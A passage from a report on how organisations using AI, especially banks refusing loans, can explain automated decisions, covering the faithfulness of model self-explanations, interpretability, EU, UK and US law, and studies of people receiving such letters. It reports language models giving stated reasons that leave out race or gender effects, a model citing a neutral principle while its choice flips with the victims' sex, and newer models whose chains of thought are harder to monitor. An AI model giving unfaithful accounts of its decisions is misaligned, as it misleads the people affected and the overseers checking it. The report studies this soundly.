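Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt demanded only the top 10%. In emergency triage, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made decisions less accurate and more sensitive to gender. A bank that first asks a model for only a yes or no, and asks for reasons only after a complaint, may therefore get an explanation of a different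 decision from the one it acted on.

### Evidence that self-explanations are useful

An explanation can omit things and still carry information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well explanations help someone predict what a model will do. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer and has to guess what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

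(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides 10 of the missing 30 points, so its score is one third.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Every model's explanations helped on average. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar experiment that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

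Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, and most of the benefit remained. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. So roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply from the case and the answer. The remaining tenth suggests that models have some access to their own decision process that outsiders lack.

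Between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The explanations were also much more useful for diabetes cases, where the average score was 43%, than for moral dilemmas, where it was 6%.

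These results are compatible with the omission of race and gender from explanations of hiring decisions, because the two findings measure different things. An explanation that correctly identifies experience as important will predict many decisions even if it omits a five-point advantage for women. In the income-prediction task, changes in education made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The misleading explanations seem to have come more from difficulty describing complicated judgements than from hiding embarrassing ones, at least where the models had no clear incentive to hide anything.

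Like feature attributions, these explanations are reliable enough to suggest what to check next, but not to prove why a model refused one person. Rudin's objection also applies, because someone reading a single letter can't tell whether its explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

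### Reading the model's internals

If stated reasons are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to read the model's activations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to do this completely, by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Translating activations into ordinary text is easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

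Lindsey also gives a reason to expect that written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The hiring and lending experiments used older models, so they do not show how often the newest models leave out what influenced their answers.

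Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread earlier evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone would still have to work out how those neurons combined to produce the decision to refuse a particular applicant.

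Partial knowledge of the internals can still be useful. Karvonen and Marks found a direction in the activations that separated, for example, Black from White candidates. If v is the model's activation for a résumé, u is that direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, their correction is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 6, the correction sets every résumé's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The correction reduces a bias but doesn't explain any individual decision. It also requires access to the activations, which a bank renting a model from a provider usually lacks.

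### What a deployer can offer as reasons

An organization that uses a language model to make decisions should check the model's stated reasons before sending them. For example, if the stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt, the bank can lower the debt in a copy of the file and run the model again. An approval would show that the debt mattered. Another refusal would be less conclusive, because the debt and some other factor may each be enough to cause a refusal. To find factors that the stated reasons leave out, the bank has to vary names, religions and other details across many files, using the same prompt and settings as in its real decisions.

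What-if queries also need to be repeated. In the loan example, the bank could run the original and corrected files 20 times each. If the model approved the original once and the corrected file 18 times, the missed payment would clearly matter. If it approved the original 9 times and the corrected file 12 times, the difference could easily be chance, and the more serious finding would be that the bank's decision on either file is close to random.

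A safer design gives the language model less to decide. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a small program, which then computes the answer. The program is a faithful account of that last step because it produced the answer. The method does not work for open-ended judgements, but a bank could similarly have a language model extract income, debts and payments from an applicant's documents and leave the decision to a readable scorecard. The model might still make mistakes, such as attributing a stranger's missed payment to the applicant, but they would appear in a record that the applicant could check.

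## Statutes and court rulings on the explanation a person is owed

The bank in the running example may owe the applicant more than a letter of refusal, depending on where the applicant lives and how much of the decision the bank left to its model. European and American law both give some people a right to the actual reasons for a refusal. Neither settles what a deployer should send when it cannot explain its own model, so courts and regulators have had to decide.

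### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

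Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years over whether this entitled the person to an explanation of the individual decision. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties. By 2024 the debate had shifted in favour of such a right, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

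These rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an employee sign each refusal.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made that escape harder in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

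The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no right to a useful explanation, because the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand and the agency, which did understand it, would have no duty to explain it.

If an outside agency had supplied the score of 0.73 in the running example and a bank employee signed a refusal for every applicant who scored below 0.80, the case would still fall under Article 22 despite the signature. The answer is less clear if employees approve a third of the applicants below the threshold after looking at other evidence, because the Court set no percentage. The bank's figures on how often its staff depart from the score would then be important evidence.

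### A phone contract in Vienna

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the person must be told. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

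It had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This reveals very little. Suppose a company rates age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and averages the three. Someone rated 90, 80 and 10 gets 60, and so does someone rated 60 on all three. The company could truthfully tell both people that the factors had equal weight, and the first would not learn that one factor had sharply lowered an otherwise high score.

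An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment because it thought the company had told CK enough. CK went back to court, where an expert drew up a list of what she needed:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
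- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation. A check was warranted because the score the company had sent her showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month.

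### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found the violation. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. It argued mainly from purpose, since a person cannot effectively contest an automated decision, as Article 22 allows, without understanding the reasons for it.

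The organisation must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court also held that an organisation must explain even a complex calculation. Formulas need not always stay secret, since one that is useless to CK could still help an expert check the explanation she received.

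The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the calculation that was used, so explaining a second calculation made for the customer is not enough. The Court applied this requirement to the two conflicting assessments of CK. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the profile it had prepared for the operator, she was entitled to that profile as her personal data. The company also had to explain how it had reached the result in that profile and why it differed from the result it had sent her.

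The same reasoning could make some post-hoc explanations legally inadequate. A bank that trains a simple model to imitate its black box and then explains the imitation is describing a procedure it did not apply. A language model's stated reasons face the same objection if they leave out what changed the decision. The CJEU has not ruled on either practice, but a bank would take a legal risk by presenting either kind of explanation as the actual reason for its decision.

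### Variations in the data

The Court suggested a way to meet the duty without reading a model's internals. A national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of to what extent a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment does not address cases in which nobody knows how a large network combines the data. Given what the Court wrote about variations, the more natural reading is that an accurate account of how changes in the data affect the result can be enough. The judgment could also be read as requiring organisations to use models they can explain.

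The Court did not say who chooses which variations the person sees, and experiments have shown that a deployer can easily select the ones that suit it.

The loan applicant has a better chance of finding the stranger's missed payment by asking for the data on file. The Court pointed out that the right to check one's data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the duty to explain the logic, and Article 15(3) adds a right to a copy of the data. An applicant who asks only for the logic may get a good explanation of a score based on someone else's debts, so it is wise to ask for the file as well.

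### Trade secrets

Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

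This takes the decision about secrecy away from the organisation that benefits from it. It may also be the most realistic way to check faithfulness, since an authority that has the formula and the logs can compare them with the explanation. But someone must first bring a complaint, and the authority needs people who can make the comparison. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert even for a score built from factors and intervals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press notice, notes that the national court must still decide CK's dispute after the ruling.

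### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR leaves a gap where a person makes the decision with real help from a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the text, and each part of the wording limits or extends the right.

Any affected person may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean that the person does not have to prove the harm before getting an answer. AlgoSoc adds that the right can cover decisions that involve no personal data, which fall outside the GDPR.

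After SCHUFA, a person can demand an explanation from the agency that calculated a score, but Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, which is the bank using the score. A bank that buys its scores will need a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the annex. Article 6(3) also takes listed systems out of the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. AlgoSoc fears that companies will use these exceptions to avoid their duties. The Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk, so companies have less room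 to do this with credit scores.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output", which leaves room for human judgement. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the ..." and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not entitle the person to a new decision or to the records behind the original one.

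Finally, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For a loan, the division would probably look like this:

| How the bank uses the software | Where the right to an explanation comes from |
|---|---|
| A score below the threshold triggers the refusal | GDPR |
| An employee signs nearly every refusal the score suggests | GDPR, because of SCHUFA |
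| An employee weighs the score against other evidence | Article 86 |
| The software only checks that the form is complete | Probably neither |

The SCHUFA ruling widened the scope of the GDPR, which left a smaller role for Article 86. It is unclear whether someone with a GDPR right to an explanation can still use Article 86 to ask about the system's role in a decision. The words "to the extent" in Article 86 suggest that they can if the GDPR explanation leaves that role out.

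To describe the system's role, a deployer needs to know only what the software produced, who saw it and what they could do about it. The deployer can also explain the main elements of the decision if an employee had their own reasons for it. If the employee simply followed the score, however, the score is the main element, and telling the person only this explains very little. Article 86 has no equivalent of the phrase "actually applied", although a false account could hardly count as meaningful.

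### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to give companies more time to comply. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the new timetable. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone.

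On its face, Article 86 has given people this right since August, but it covers only high-risk systems. Article 6(2), in Section 1 of Chapter III, classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules as starting in December 2027. A bank could argue that, until then, no system is legally high-risk and it owes no explanation.

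An applicant could reply that Annex III already exists and that Article 86 refers to it directly. Legislators also chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. The law firm White & Case likewise writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III and does not affect other obligations relevant to high-risk systems. But its example is the transparency rules in Article 50, most of which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Neither commentary discusses Article 86, and the question remains open until a court or the European Commission settles it.

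Even if the applicant is correct, the delay weakens the right to an explanation in practice. Deployers' duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it starts only in December 2027, as do the Act's logging duties. Until then, a person may not know that there is anything to ask about. The original Act also exempted operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless the design later changed significantly, and set a separate deadline for systems used by public authorities.

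### Proposed changes to Article 22

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment concerns when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a person can argue that the decision was unnecessary because a human could have made it equally well. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that, under the proposal, the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that the automated decision was unnecessary.

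By March 2026, the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's April 2026 explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, describes a text that keeps the existing prohibition and its limited exceptions. The Commission's idea remained in a recital, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. Recitals have less force than articles, but courts use them to interpret articles.

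This change would mainly affect when organisations may fully automate a decision. Another proposal, which matters more for explanations, would give organisations broader grounds to refuse access requests. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposals to four past workplace cases. They concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than data protection. Someone who asks for the logic of an automated decision in order to contest it would have a good answer to that argument, because the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to help people contest such decisions. A worker who wants old records to support a claim for unpaid wages would be in a weaker position.

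None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until a final text takes effect, Article 22 and the two CJEU rulings stand.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

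American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks made this difficult. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, generally within 30 days. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so American applicants avoid the European dispute over which decisions count as solely automated.

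The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the explanation can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or why it matters, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

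For a points system, the commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented scorecard:

| Points for | Income | Payment record | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 12 | 15 |
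| Average of people who just passed | 22 | 25 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 34 | 24 | 17 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is payment record (13 points) when compared with people who just passed, but income (14 points) when compared with all applicants. SHAP has the same problem, because its results also depend on the choice of baseline. With a scorecard, at least, both lists of reasons follow exactly from points the lender used. A notice with two or more reasons would mention the payment record with either comparison.

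A lender using an opaque model needs feature attribution or a similar method to identify the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to understand. The Bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The Bureau can withdraw the circular because it is guidance, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

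In one respect, the American rule is harder to satisfy with a black box than the European one. The CJEU's reasoning leaves room for a statement that the model would have approved the same file without the missed payment, and such a statement is exact. The American rule requires a list of principal reasons, which is accurate only if the factors have a true order of importance, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that they do in complicated models. A lender that wants to be sure its notice is accurate has a strong reason to use an interpretable model.

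If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report in the notice. The lender must tell the applicant that they can get a free copy from the agency within 60 days and dispute any errors. Checking and disputing the report would help the applicant in the running example more than any list of reasons, provided the stranger's missed payment came from that report and not from the bank's own files.

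### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. An organisation that makes significant decisions this way must give people information about them and let them comment, have a human intervene and contest the outcome.

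The new safeguards do not define that information as what the organisation "actually applied", and an organisation could plausibly provide it without interpreting its model. The UK's version of Article 15 keeps the separate right to ask about the logic involved. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret that right, but they do not have to follow the ruling.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that come closer to the European approach. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. On request, a business must explain in plain language how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output about them, and how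 the business used that output.

Such an explanation has to concern the person's own case, so a generic description of the software should not be enough. Whether a business can comply without interpreting its model will depend on how much detail the regulator expects about the logic. In California a business may withhold trade secrets, whereas in the EU it must submit them to an authority or a court. California's rules would also do little for the loan applicant, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

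Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, came closest to requiring the full contestability package. If a high-risk system was a substantial factor in an adverse decision, the deployer would have to tell the person the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. The principal reasons are hard to give when the model is opaque, as under the federal credit rules, but a deployer could provide everything else from its records and with its own staff.

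The Act was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 so that they could revise it. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what deployers in Colorado must do now. It does show that a legislature can combine a statement of the AI system's role in the decision, the correction of records and an appeal in a single duty. For the loan applicant, the source of the data would be the most useful part of the notice, because it would show where to look for the stranger's missed payment.

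## Guidance and studies of recipients: what a plain-language explanation should contain

Laws require an explanation to be "clear and meaningful" or to state the "principal reasons", but a bank's staff must still decide what to write in the letter. Researchers have asked people what they want an explanation to include, and have tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes. Regulators and consumer groups have listed what to include.

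### What people ask for when they want to object

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. The interviews centred on a system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals but had not yet put into use. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of an illegal rental, and civil servants would use the estimate to decide whether to investigate.

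Each participant read a mock letter from their own city, stating that the housing department had found their home to be illegally rented. The letter was a first warning, mentioned penalties of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the system's purpose, data, model and performance, with a SHAP-style list of factors and numbers.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors did not explain this. The largest numbers were +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported the home was anonymous. Together they made up about two thirds of the listed total, yet neither is evidence that anyone broke the rules. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant complained. A copy of an online advert for the home, or a note that the city had no licence on record, would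 have been far more useful.

The participants wanted a reason so that they could work out what had happened. If they had broken a rule, some would have accepted the warning. If they had a licence that the city had overlooked, they could show it. If they had never rented out the home, that would be much harder to prove, and some began to question the system only in this situation. Similarly, facts about the model are of little use to the loan applicant until they know that the refusal depends on a missed payment.

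Interest in the model also depended on what people knew about AI. Yurrita and colleagues recruited seven participants at each of three levels of AI literacy (low, medium and high). Those with low literacy mostly did not want to know how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Those with medium literacy were interested in the data, partly so they could ask about privacy and bias. Only the few who had worked on AI fairness felt able to use details of how developers had built the model.

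Almost everyone wanted a short, simple account of their own case, with more detail available for those who looked for it. They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. Many resented having to prove their innocence after the system made a mistake, and a few thought the city should compensate them for their time.

The disputes were imagined, and all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The case also differs from lending because a city can point to a rule that someone broke. A bank refuses a loan because of a forecast, so the most concrete reason it can give is the score, the threshold and the facts that mattered most. A few participants said they would not have looked at the information sheet outside an interview, although some had noticed problems with the system only after reading it. The letter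 itself should therefore include everything a person needs in order to object, rather than link to it.

### What regulation experts mean by an explanation

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, put similar questions to 14 experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped prepare the EU's AI Act. In interviews of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision. They then advised both sides in a dispute over welfare fraud. The system in that case belongs to a French social security agency and covers 13 million households, about 100,000 of which the agency flags each year for detailed investigation.

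The experts often said that people need an explanation to contest a decision, but they used "explanation" in two senses. These resemble Brandes's distinction between describing how a decision arose and justifying it. For the experts, justification also included why the system is used at all and who is responsible for it.

Schmude and colleagues asked what a woman flagged by the French system should do. One expert replied that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that count against people like her and that she can hardly change. The agency's model is a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of statistical model to interpret, so opacity was not the main obstacle. Several experts thought individual challenges would achieve little until the agency changed its policy, and the experts saw collective action as a better way to challenge patterns of decisions.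 A good letter can explain the policy, but someone who objects to it will usually need support from others to contest it.

### Explanations that convince people of wrong answers

Interviews reveal what people want from an explanation. Experiments can test whether it helps them, and the results are rather discouraging.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch from their own judgement to an AI suggestion, which came with no explanation, highlights, a bar chart or a text. A useful explanation should lead people to switch much more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

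| Explanation and participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced participants did better with text, but with bar charts they switched to wrong suggestions more often than to right ones. This is a problem for refusal letters, which are text and go to many people who know little about AI.

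Asking recipients whether a letter was helpful is not a good way to test it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. Participants rated the model's own reasoning lowest, finding it helpful in 56.5% of responses. The highest ratings went to explanations produced separately, which had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. Explanations that seemed unhelpful made people suspicious, and they were usually right to be, because most of the answers those explanations accompanied were wrong.

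*When AI Persuades* (2026) tested explanations designed to mislead. Participants trusted these almost exactly as much as harmless ones. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system. Prior knowledge gave some protection to people who were confident in it, but only a minority relied on it. People who have received an adverse decision have relevant prior knowledge about their own lives. Our applicant, for example, knows whether they missed a payment in March, even though they cannot judge whether a credit model is sound.

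An explanation can also distract the people who are supposed to check the system. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they considered an AI tool's advice on shift plans. Users valued the explanations, but these had no significant effect on how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Users also looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were deciding on, so they seemed to read the explanation instead of checking the plan. A bank employee reviewing a refusal could easily do the same.

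The participants in these experiments were using AI advice and had not just lost a loan or a benefit. Someone refused by a bank has a motive to doubt its reasons and may be harder to convince. But if a persuasive letter has even part of the same effect, some people with good grounds for an appeal will not make one.

### Guidance from Austria, BEUC and the United Kingdom

The most detailed guidance on Article 86 of the AI Act is the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Viennese institute wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry. The institute reads the article's short wording as requiring a deployer to explain:

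- the main reasons for the decision, including the person's input data
- how much weight each criterion had
- the most important effects on the person
- roughly how the system processes data
- what the system contributed, and whether people could correct its output and did so
- whether its contribution was low, medium or high

It also recommends naming the responsible department, the legal basis and the authority that handles complaints. The institute acknowledges that courts may not adopt its reading.

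The manual is inconsistent about whether the deployer must report the human part of the decision. This is mandatory in its list, but its sample reply to an applicant marks the section on human review as a recommendation. The list is more convincing, because describing the system's role requires describing what was left for people to do. The scale from low to high is also too vague, because "high" could cover both a score that automatically triggers a refusal and a score that an employee follows after careful thought.

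A companion manual for consumers contains a template request and sensible advice to ask in writing, rely on both the GDPR and Article 86 if in doubt, and keep a record of every exchange. But the template reply in the business manual has no place for the threshold or the source of the data. It mentions a complaint to a public authority but no way to ask the company itself to reconsider its decision.

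BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, asks for more in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, so an explanation must be good enough for people to decide whether and how to complain. It wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data they used and how that data led to the outcome, without waiting for a request. It also argues that any company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons quickly.

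BEUC's most valuable proposal is probably to explain decisions without waiting for a request, because people who don't know that a system was involved cannot ask about it. BEUC is less realistic in expecting explanations to reveal violations such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. A company that knows it has broken the law is unlikely to say so in a letter to a customer. It is easier to make the company state specific facts that an authority can later check against the logs, such as whether an employee opened the file.

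The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published draft guidance on fully automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires organisations to give people information about the actual decision rather than repeat the privacy notice. For a loan, the ICO suggests that a person might need to know what data the organisation processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. When it announces the decision, the organisation must also explain how the person can comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

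The draft covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. In November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects that courts will have to take the code into account.

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, older British guidance that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, also covers decisions that people make with AI assistance. It lists six types of explanation, which cover the rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Under the guidance, if a person played a meaningful part in the decision, the recipient should also learn how and why that person reached their judgement. The guidance never had the force of a statutory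 code, and it now carries a notice that it is under review.

### The role statement, item by item

These sources agree on enough to draw up a role statement. In the table, "required" means that the item is mandatory under EU or UK law for at least some decisions, according to a court, the ICO or the Austrian manual. "Recommended" items appear in the sources only as good practice. "Inferred" items follow from the studies and from what a person needs in order to contest a decision.

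| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| That the deployer used an AI system | Required | The AI Act for high-risk systems, from December 2027; the ICO for fully automated decisions |
| The system's version and the date | Inferred | A what-if query must use the version that made the decision |
| What the system produced | Required | The Austrian reading of Article 86; the ICO |
| Whether the output decided, screened, ranked or advised | Required | Article 86 covers the system's "role" |
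| What people did and could change | Required | The Austrian list, although the model letter only recommends a section on human review |
| The data used and their source | Required | The GDPR, at least on request |
| The main factors | Required | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; the Austrian manual |
| The threshold | Inferred | Without it, a person cannot tell how close the decision was |
| What the deployer did not consider | Inferred | People need to know what new evidence to send |
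| Known error rates | Recommended | The older UK guidance, under safety and performance |
| What the deployer cannot explain | Inferred | Convincing explanations can create false trust |
| How to correct data, appeal and get records | Required | The ICO for appeals; the GDPR for records and corrections |

The words "decided, screened, ranked or advised" are more informative than a scale from low to high. A system has decided a case if the outcome follows from its output without anyone's agreement. It has screened cases if it removed some before anyone looked at them, and ranked them if it set the order in which staff consider them. It has advised if an employee sees the output and is free to disagree. A ranking can have the same effect as a refusal. If an employer reads the first 20 of 500 ranked applications and then fills the post, the person in 300th place misses out without anyone having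 considered or rejected their application.

To explain human involvement, the deployer should report what employees had the power to do and whether they used that power. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent about giving people a meaningful role, so an applicant learns little from a bare mention of human oversight. The applicant would learn much more from a statement such as "An employee may approve loans below the threshold and did so in 3 of 400 cases last year."

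A bank cannot list everything it ignored, but it can name the ignored information that applicants would expect to count, such as years of on-time rent payments. Evidence of this kind is the most likely to change a reviewer's mind.

Error rates are hard for a lender to measure because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can report how many of its borrowers defaulted compared with the number the system predicted. It can also report how often a review changes a decision, although that figure depends on who asks for a review. It should not present the applicant's score of 0.73 as an error rate.

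A plain-language explanation needs only one honest sentence about the model's inner workings. The Austrian manual accepts that a complete explanation of a complex model is probably impossible, but warns deployers not to use this as an excuse for leaving things out.

### Two letters about the same loan

A typical poor letter might read:

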